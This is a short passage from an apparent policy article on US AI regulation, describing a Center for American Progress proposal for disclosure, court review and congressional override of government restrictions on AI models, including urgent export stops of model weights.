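The Center for American Progress would go further than Obernolte's exclusivity clause by requiring disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override for every government restriction on a model, whichever law officials use. These safeguards would apply even if an official avoided the word "catastrophic". They would also apply when BIS had to stop a shipment of model weights to North Korea within hours, so Congress would have to let such orders take effect at once and review them afterwards.
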